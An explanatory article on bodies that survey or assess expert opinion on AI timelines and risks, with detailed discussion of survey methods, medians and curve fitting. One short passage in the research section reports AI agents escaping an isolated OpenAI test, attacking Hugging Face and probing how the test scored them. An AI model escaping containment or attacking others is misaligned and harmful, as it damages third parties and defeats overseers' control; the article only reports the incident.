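# Organisations that report expert opinion on AI timelines and risks

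## What does aggregating expert opinion on AI mean, and which bodies do it?

An aggregator of expert opinion is an organisation whose main product is a report of what many experts think, including where they disagree. Those that cover artificial intelligence (AI) ask how fast the technology will progress, when it will match people and what could go wrong. Some run surveys or forecasting platforms, while others bring scientists together to write an account of the evidence. Most of this work is little more than ten years old, and the United Nations set up its own panel only in August 2025.

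People who all seem qualified to judge the risks of AI make very different claims about them in the news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving gave about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no percentage but holds that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of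 the field, considers 10% within a decade reasonable but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, meanwhile, want AI development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, while Irving named no date, so one person could hold both figures without contradiction. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records in a note that his figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

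Predicted dates vary just as much. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That August Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimated that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person was five to ten years away. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said human-level AI already exists while 3.9% said nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

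Experts' statements to reporters don't show which view is common among experts, because the people who speak to reporters are not a representative sample. Gathering more of these statements doesn't help much. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade concedes that the group is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

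*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents can matter. It reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question that AI Impacts, a Berkeley project that surveys AI researchers, had asked in 2023: how likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? The median answer was 5% among the 1,321 researchers and in the 40–60% band at Harvard. The paper attributes much of the difference to the self-selected audience, along with small changes to the question and the more than two years between the polls.

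### Research, aggregation and advocacy

Research produces new evidence. For example, in July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found things that nobody outside OpenAI could have known before: about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them.

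Aggregating expert opinion means reporting how experts interpret the evidence. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, show what AI researchers believe but add no new facts about AI systems. For instance, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 10%.

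Advocacy is work meant to bring about a particular policy or decision. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton, published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They also wanted developers to initially keep the most advanced models cut off from outside networks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

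Such a letter carries the views of hundreds of scientists, as a survey does, but it includes only people who agree with it. Four hundred signatures show that those scientists hold the view, but not how many others would have refused to sign. AI Impacts knows how many people it invited to its survey and how many answered, and it could have published a result whatever the answers were. Readers can therefore see how common an opinion is among those who replied, and debate whether those who didn't reply think differently.

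One organisation may do all of these things. Anthropic builds AI systems and studies them. It also runs surveys: Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the company's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff, against 39% of the adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. And in September 2026 its chief executive called publicly for a slower pace of development. (The survey is also a reminder that a count of opinions need not be a count of expert opinions. The employees of one company know a great deal about AI, but they share an employer and a stake in the outcome.)

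Individuals can also fit more than one label. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs one scientific assessment of AI, co-chairs another, and signed the October letter. The labels therefore fit pieces of work better than people or institutions, but even a single document can be hard to classify if it both assesses evidence and calls for a decision. For example, the UN's new panel used its first thematic brief, on AI agents, to urge governments to act before scientists have explained exactly how accidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

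### Two families of aggregator

Some aggregators collect numbers. Their basic method is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from experts. Everyone receives the same question with the same definitions and replies in the same form, which makes the answers comparable. A journalist who phones six professors is also asking experts, but each professor may have a different event in mind.

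AI Impacts aggregates expert opinion through mass surveys. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to every author it can reach from its chosen venues, which avoids having the organisers decide who counts as an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a smaller standing panel and collects written reasons along with the figures. Its panel includes superforecasters, generalists who may know little about AI but have a proven record of accurate forecasts on other subjects in past tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

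Metaculus is an open platform where members of the public post forecasts and revise them as news arrives. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus resolves the question and scores everyone who took part. Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters* reports more than 11,000 resolved questions, on subjects far beyond AI. The company uses participants' records on these questions to pick the forecasters it hires out to clients such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some participants are now AI systems, and in September 2026 an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time. Metaculus also runs contests between its professionals and AI forecasting programs. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals led by a margin too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

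The other kind of aggregation is the scientific assessment, a written report in which appointed experts state what the evidence shows and where they disagree. The experts work mainly from published research and have to agree on the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, contains a typical passage on sudden jumps in ability. It describes how AI models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, where one might have expected gradual improvement, and reports that researchers disagree on how unpredictable such jumps really are. The passage explains what the dispute is about and why it matters for planning, but not how many researchers are on each side, which a survey could have shown. A bare survey figure such as 10%, however, comes with no account of the reasoning behind it.

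The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also belongs to this second family. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel's mandate is to record scientific consensus and disagreements, and to inform policy decisions without recommending any. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

| Body | Begun | Whom it asks | What it publishes | How often |
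|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 (first survey) | Researchers with papers at leading AI venues | Survey results: dates, probabilities, opinions | Rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 (first AI risk tournament) | AI experts, superforecasters, members of the public | Forecasts with written reasons | Repeated survey waves since June 2025 |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Anyone who joins; selected professionals for paid work | Running forecasts and tournament results | Continuously |
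| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Scientists appointed to write and advise | A written assessment | Yearly, most recently in February 2026 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | Its 40 members, who may consult others | An annual report and thematic briefs | Yearly: July 2026, then May 2027 |

The last column matters more in this field than in most. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the answers it gathered in December 2024, and AI systems changed a great deal in that time. A Metaculus forecast, by contrast, can change within hours of new developments.

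### Timelines, medians and consensus

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach stated levels of ability. A careful estimate gives probabilities for a range of dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Shortening this to "AGI in 2034" leaves out the 18 years between his 25% and 75% dates, which show how uncertain he is.

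AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most mental work, but definitions differ. Alexander defines it as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. AI Impacts instead asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. More than a fifth of the Cybernews respondents think AGI is already here, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because the surveys also asked different people, nearly two years apart, but a date is still close to useless without its definition. AI may also be able to do jobs long before it is used for them. Alexander sees only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even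 half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

To combine many answers into one, aggregators usually report the median, which is the middle value when the answers are put in order. Suppose five researchers are asked when they expect AGI, and they answer 2028, 2031, 2042, 2075 and never. The median is 2042. The median is more practical here than the mean (the sum divided by the number of answers), because one extreme answer barely moves it and "never" can't be averaged. But only one of the five expects AGI near 2042. The two who expect it sooner would want preparations now, and the two who answered 2075 and never would probably consider that a waste of money.

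A consensus is a statement that everyone, or nearly everyone, in a group accepts. These five researchers have no consensus on a date for AGI. They could all accept the statement "experts differ by decades on when AGI will arrive", and an assessment panel might well publish it, but it wouldn't help a reader who wanted a year.

The median can misrepresent real answers too. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which worldwide pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reported that 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. When the answers are ordered from slow to fast, the median is the current pace, although it was the least popular of the three. A headline saying that AI researchers want to keep the current pace would match the median but misdescribe the 68% who chose a faster or slower one.

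Aggregators can show how much experts disagree by publishing the spread of forecasts alongside the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, which forecast whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions. A quarter of the experts gave it a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The median was 60%, which by itself could suggest that the experts were all mildly optimistic.

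Even a true consensus would only show what experts believe, and they could all be wrong. AI Impacts sees little reason to think its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable. It asks readers to treat them as rough estimates and says further analysis is a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

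## Why would anyone want a separate body for this?

People who want a separate aggregator for AI rarely set out their case step by step, but most of it comes down to this argument:

1. Important decisions depend on how fast AI will progress and what could go wrong.
2. The people whose forecasts get the most attention often have a commercial or political stake in them.
3. No research group has much reason to report what its rivals think.
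4. So a body with no position of its own would supply something that is missing.

A forecast matters to a decision only if a different forecast would change the decision. A government that would fund AI safety research whether AGI came in 2030 or 2060 has little use for a better forecast. Timing matters much more for work that takes years to prepare, such as safety standards or a new regulator, and for funders who must choose between quick projects and slow ones. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, produced several technical reports on AI timelines to guide its grants, according to *AI Timelines* (2021) by Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive.

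Even where timing matters, a date may not be enough. The blogger Trevor Klee, who made one of the proposals below, expected any regulator who heard a forecast of human-level AI to ask what to do about it today. Some decisions need expert opinion but not a forecast. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art". Someone has to say which tools those are, and AI researchers have not agreed. The need for expert opinion is therefore somewhat wider than the argument assumes, though officials may ignore the opinions they get.

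Amodei, Hassabis and the heads of Nvidia and Meta have commercial stakes in AI, since the value of their businesses depends on it. Karnofsky thought that relying only on the people who build AI to predict its arrival was like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI developers have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building. Political stakes matter too. Bommasani contrasts what two American vice-presidents said at international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted governments to address the full range of AI risks, while in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. New evidence had appeared by then, but a new administration had also taken office.

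However, a stake doesn't show which way a forecast is biased. A chief executive could exaggerate the speed of progress to attract investors, or play down the dangers to avoid regulation. Some prominent people in the debate have no obvious stake. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Coxon gave his warning as he resigned. If someone has a stake, that is a good reason to compare their forecast with those of people who have none, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

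The claim about rivals is too strong. Karnofsky's own article presents a survey of AI researchers alongside several other methods of estimating when "transformative AI" will arrive. He uses the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The methods gave probabilities from 20% to 80% for its arrival by 2100, and he included them all in one table. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside experts to review many of its reports, and some of the reviewers disagreed significantly. But many of the studies in the table came from Open Philanthropy itself, and Karnofsky decided how much weight to give each one.

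Research groups can report other people's views, but nothing obliges them to do it even-handedly, and they get little credit for it. Bommasani notes that AI researchers give less prestige to surveys and meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier studies) than to new findings. Klee similarly complained that AGI forecasters kept producing individual theories, so that even a correct prediction would be lost among counterarguments.

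All this supports even-handed reporting, but a university, a conference or an existing institute could do that as well as a new organisation could. More of this reporting also exists now than when people first argued for a separate body. In 2021 there was no International AI Safety Report, no UN panel and no repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

### Three proposals

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a contest for essays on the future of AI. Klee responded in an essay that the field had enough writing but lacked shared data and models, which another $1.5 million in prizes would not produce. The essay mentions FTX's "very recent financial troubles", which dates it to about November 2022.

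Klee wanted one report that everyone could refer to and build on. A few respected people from universities and business would set up the organisation, and a paid team would write the report in about six months. The report would build its AGI forecasts from scratch and state every assumption, so that readers who doubted a date could see which assumption they disagreed with. It would also cover the effects AI was already having and ways to limit the harm, and include a plain-language version for policymakers. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

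Klee thought AI forecasting was mature enough for a separate body. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that the warming so far was no bigger than natural variation in the climate, and the panel still became the standard reference. But the comparison is a bit generous to AI. By 1990 climate scientists had more than thirty years of carbon dioxide measurements and agreed on what a degree of warming was, whereas AI forecasters still disagree about what would count as AGI.

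The plan would have cost only about $1.1 million, for fifteen writers at $75,000 each, and Klee saw the Future Fund as the obvious organisation to put it together. Then FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's whole team resigned, as former team member Nick Beckstead recorded in an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022).

A year later the idea had much more powerful supporters. On 27 October 2023 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Its seven authors included DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Amodei. They too modelled their panel on the IPCC. Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society around the world would regularly report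 on what AI could do, what risks it posed and when it might reach particular milestones. The panel would cover only safety and security, and would have no power to regulate or make policy.

Some of these aims are hard to reconcile. Suleyman and colleagues wanted a panel free from commercial bias, but they also wanted AI companies to trust it with detailed information and promised to protect their intellectual property. At least two of the authors worked for such companies. They also wanted the panel to estimate timelines while keeping its analysis independent of opinion, but any estimate of when a future technology will arrive must contain someone's judgement. On funding and governance, they mostly listed questions for further discussion. Within days, governments meeting at the UK's AI Safety Summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same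 topics.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wanted AI researchers to organise themselves instead, and proposed that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take the lead. He distinguishes generating evidence, which thousands of papers do, from synthesising it, which he thinks the International AI Safety Report does best. He thinks the field also needs a way for scientists to form a consensus where none yet exists. He argues that the report could not take that on as well, because writing it already occupies more than a hundred people for many months.

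Bommasani suggested starting with trials that need few resources. A standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS could also invite papers that survey researchers' opinions or examine why studies conflict, and it could stage debates, with surveys before and after the conference to measure how far people agree. He took from the IPCC the principle that experts should reach agreement by reasoning together rather than by voting.

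NeurIPS is an attractive option because more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024 and researchers already respect it. But it depends on the AI industry for much of its funding, and many of its attendees and leaders work in industry. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this the way it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can let a colleague take over, which a conference can't easily do when the conflict involves its sponsors.

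He wants consensus on questions such as which tests of AI systems to trust and how regulators should decide which models to cover. One common rule is based on the number of computing operations used in training, and an American executive order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. He deliberately avoids asking whether regulating AI is a good idea, and his examples don't include AGI dates. His proposal would therefore leave much of the demand for AI forecasts unmet, though it might produce agreement sooner.

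### The economists' panel at Chicago Booth

All these plans aim to produce a written consensus. Economists have long had a simpler system that reports individual opinions. Brian Barry and Anil Kashyap set up the Economic Experts Panel at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, within its Initiative on Global Markets (IGM). It began with 40 leading American economists, according to Freakonomics. The school's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets now runs three panels, whose members are all senior faculty at elite universities in the United States and Europe, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*.

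The founders also faced the problem of loud voices. The economist Justin Wolfers joked that every position has at least one idiot willing to defend it in public, and that the idiot sounds respectable if he calls himself an economist. *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* repeats the joke with approval. *Dawn* reported in January 2013 that the school wanted to find out what economists agree on, where they disagree and how certain they are.

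Faculty at the school choose a topic and write one or more short statements about it. Each panel member can strongly agree, agree, be uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or give no opinion. Members who answer also rate their confidence on a ten-point scale, and any member may add a comment. The centre publishes the answers with the economists' names. It reports one total that counts everyone equally and another that weights answers by confidence. If three economists agree with a confidence of 3 and two disagree with a confidence of 9, agreement is 60 per cent in the first total but only a third in the second, or 9 of 27 confidence points.

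Readers can also look up how an individual voted. For example, the Clark Center asked whether cancelling most programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, would seriously harm the most vulnerable people in recipient countries. The labour economist David Autor strongly agreed, with a confidence of 10, while the median answer was "agree", with a confidence of 6. Publishing names makes it harder to answer carelessly, though it may also make people reluctant to give an unpopular answer.

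The panel found the agreement its founders expected. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) found broad consensus on many questions, especially those that economists had already studied a great deal. It found no link between members' answers and their observable characteristics, except that men were slightly more likely to give an opinion. A 2016 analysis, however, reported that answers clustered by political leaning and by university department. Few of the economic questions on which the panel agrees have as thin a literature as AI timelines, so a similar panel on AI would probably agree much less.

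The results also depend on who writes the statements. In 2019 the panel rejected two statements meant to represent modern monetary theory, an unorthodox account of government spending. Bill Mitchell, one of the theory's proponents, replied that he would have rejected them too, because they misrepresented it. Panel members also often complained about undefined terms such as "greatly". Since September 2022 the centre has used only two words to describe the size of effects, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. "Substantial" means large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour in question, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear even if experts might not call the effect substantial. These definitions help, but economists could still disagree about which differences matter.

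Some admirers have suggested copying the panel in other fields, including epidemiology and AI. This would be fairly cheap, and other disciplines, such as philosophy and international relations, already have comparable surveys. The main objection is that nobody can easily check whether the answers were right. Most of the panel's statements are causal claims of the form "if a government does X, Y will follow", and checking one would require knowing what would have happened without X. Autor made the same point about another effect the Clark Center asked him to judge, commenting that no research design could measure it.

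For example, the Clark Center asked its panel whether robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in advanced countries if labour market institutions and job training stayed the same. They won't stay the same, and if unemployment rises, governments will probably change their training programmes. Economists will then argue about what would have happened otherwise. The panel could ask its members years later whether their earlier answers still look right, but that would mostly measure whether they had changed their minds.

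The objection matters less for AI timelines than for economics. Anyone can check in 2029 whether an AI system did X by the end of 2028, provided that X is defined well enough. The objection matters a great deal for policy questions, such as whether a law would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Forecasts of human extinction have a more basic problem, because nobody would be alive to score a correct one. An AI version of the Chicago panel could therefore test its members on short-range events, but it would have to take their views on policy and extinction largely on trust.

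### Who are the experts?

Organisers of an economics panel know where to find economists, but the panel's members sometimes doubt that they are the right people to ask. When the Clark Center asked its panel whether ending enforcement of an American anti-bribery law would increase corruption worldwide, the median member agreed that it would. Caroline Hoxby gave no opinion, commenting that most economists lacked the expertise to say.

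This difficulty affects nearly every question about AI timelines. In 2021 Karnofsky pointed out that no established field studied when transformative AI would arrive. Estimating the date involves comparing AI systems with brains, projecting the cost of training them, judging whether economic growth could accelerate sharply and checking how past predictions about AI turned out. Those tasks belong to neuroscience, computer science, economics and history, and no job or qualification covers them all. Karnofsky thought AI researchers were a poor substitute for a proper field, partly because they showed signs of not having thought very hard about the question.

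He also doubted that the subject would fit into a university, because forecasting AI resembles predicting who will win an election, whereas political scientists mostly study how elections and governments work. That left no obvious institution to do the work. For an aggregator, the objection is that a report of expert opinion assumes there are experts on the subject, and a respectable organisation could make a collection of guesses look like knowledge.

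Karnofsky found the lack of a field frightening and hoped that one would develop, but he did not conclude that people should ignore the forecasts until then. He thought it dangerous to wait for a mature consensus while AI advanced. Someone could accept this case for acting early and still think that an aggregator with a panel of doubtful experts would add little.

Supporters of an aggregator can reply that it doesn't have to decide who the experts are. It can put the same questions to several groups, report each group's answers separately and explain why they differ. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and collaborators, took this approach with 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Readers can then see how much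 the answer to a question depends on which group they trust, which is very little when the groups agree.

The experts in that survey largely agreed that AI would reshape the economy but disagreed sharply about how much, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). A joint statement would have hidden much of this disagreement. Almost 200 economists and AI leaders signed a statement that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", according to the Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of ‘unprecedented transformation’*. Because of the word "may", people who think this is 10% likely and people who think it is 90% likely could both sign.

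The reply works against the objection that an aggregator needs a single authoritative group of experts, but someone still has to choose the groups and the people in them. A survey of AI timelines might reasonably include neuroscientists and historians, for instance, and leaving them out could change the result. A careful account of disagreement also doesn't show that any of the groups can forecast AI. Four groups guessing at random would disagree too, so readers also need to know how well each group has done on earlier questions.

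Reporting the causes of disagreement is harder than reporting its size. Anyone can calculate how far apart the groups' answers are, but to explain the gap, staff have to read respondents' reasons and work out which ones led to the different forecasts. Two respondents may give the same reason for opposite conclusions, or mention an argument that had little effect on their forecast. The organisation then has to rely on its own judgement, even if it takes no position on when AGI will arrive.

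If disagreement is the most useful thing to report, an AI panel also has reason to be careful about copying the IPCC. Bommasani acknowledges criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead it to leave out or play down extreme possibilities, because experts agree more easily on expected outcomes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

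## How do thousands of survey answers become one date or one probability?

AI Impacts takes its dates for HLMI from its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It calculated its most recent date, 2042, in several steps, so that need not be a year any respondent gave. At some of these steps, a different but equally reasonable choice would have produced a different year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation in detail for the October 2023 survey. Katja Grace, the paper's first author, leads AI Impacts.

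### Who receives the survey and who answers it

The team began with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five conferences or in one journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The 2022 survey had gone only to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Asking a wider group could have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind. But where the team checked, 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample.

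To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team offered about a thousand people $50, or the same amount for charity, and offered another thousand nothing. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Half of the respondents finished within about 16 minutes, so the pay was generous. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because mentioning extinction might have attracted people with strong views about it. After at least four reminders, 2,778 people had answered, a response rate of 15%. The response rate in December 2024 was 10%, according to Portfolio.

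To keep the questionnaire short, the software assigned most questions to a random subset of respondents, so nobody received all of them. In 2022, 738 people took part but only 149 answered the most general question about human extinction. Most of the other 589 never saw it, though a reader could easily assume they had refused to answer. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace has since complained in AI Impacts' FAQ that misunderstandings make people underrate the survey's methods, but she concedes that the terse write-up of the 2022 round may be partly to blame.

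Random assignment also lets the team test how wording affects answers. The team often writes two or more versions of a question and gives each respondent one at random. If two large groups then give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the reason, since the groups should otherwise be alike.

### From three answers to a curve

The survey asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed years: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? The other half get fixed probabilities: in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%? Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. (Most other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

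Researchers first have to correct or delete some answers. In 2023, 196 people gave HLMI a lower probability of having arrived by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, so the survey team deleted those answers. Others typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years.

The next step turns each person's three points into a curve that covers every future year. The team uses the gamma distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

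F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

A program picks two numbers for each respondent so that the curve passes as close as possible to the three points. The number *k* sets the curve's shape and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter period, while Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. When *k* is 1, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). Someone who answers 10% within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 66 fits this formula almost exactly, with *θ* at about 29. This person's curve also gives probabilities for other years, such as a 29% chance of HLMI within 10 years and a 75% chance within 40.

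A gamma curve starts at zero today and always climbs towards 100%. It cannot level off at 70%, so it cannot represent a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist. It also has only two adjustable numbers, so it will usually miss at least one of the three points slightly.

The team combines the curves by averaging everyone's probability for each future year. These averages form a new curve, and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%. This can give a very different result from averaging the dates. Suppose three researchers have curves of the simple kind that reach 50% after 5, 20 and 100 years. The average of those dates is about 42 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after only 18. If the third researcher says 1,000 years instead of 100, the average date rises to 342 years, while the averaged curve reaches 50% after 22. Even an answer of "never"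 would raise that to only about 23, which is why the team could enter 100 million years without distorting the result.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey, with its own definition of high-level machine intelligence, in which respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. A few answers hundreds or thousands of years away are enough to put the mean 41 years after the median, and a newspaper could have reported either year as what experts expect.

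Averaging the curves avoids this problem but tends to give an earlier date than the middle respondent's. If the three researchers reach 50% after 5, 100 and 200 years, the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 56 years, well before the middle researcher's 100. By then, the researcher who expects HLMI soonest is almost certain of it and contributes nearly a third to the average probability, and the other two contribute the rest of the 50%. The 2023 result of 2047 is therefore not the middle respondent's date, although people often describe it that way. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a median estimate.

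### How much the choices matter

The choice of curve matters most when people's answers stop short of 50%. For example, a respondent might give 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. A gamma curve that comes within one percentage point of all three answers reaches 50% after about 64 years and 90% after about 213. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits the answers just as well but reaches 50% after about 73 years and 90% after more than 500. The choice matters less for respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, because they named their own 50% year.

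Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the 2023 data to see how the choice of curve and of pooling rule (the formula that combines many forecasts into one) affects the headline result. His code is open source, so anyone can replace the gamma curve or the averaging and see how the date changes. AI Impacts links to the reanalysis and the code from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the page that announces the newest results.

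However, no recalculation can remove the effect of how the team asked the question. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Earlier surveys had found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the date of 2047. Using only one version would have moved that date seven years earlier or ten years later.

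The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the one before, which made the team more confident about what the average researcher thinks. The larger sample did not make the researchers agree more or forecast better. They may not realise how much their views differ. When the team asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

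### Tasks and occupations

The survey also asks about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both this question and the one on HLMI, the survey asks respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The dates below are from Grace and colleagues up to 2023 and from Portfolio for the last round.

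| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey. Small changes to its code and data cleaning moved the date by a year.)

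The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wording can't explain this shift, since the questions stayed almost the same, and of the two question versions used in 2023, even the one with the later date came out earlier than the combined 2022 result. Portfolio notes that the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 from changes in the forecast.

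It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. The survey also asks when AI will manage particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that reaches the American Top 40. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. These changes are small compared with the 13-year change in the date for all tasks. Perhaps the researchers had revised their view of the hardest tasks, which the list may not include. Or perhaps the general mood about AI affects answers to a question as broad as HLMI more than answers to a question about laundry.

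The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, while respondents to the first survey, in 2016, gave it the same chance by 2025. Researchers in 2023 therefore thought HLMI was less likely in the very near term than those in 2016 had, but more likely by the middle of the century.

In every survey, respondents put full automation more than half a century after HLMI, and this gap is harder to accept. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

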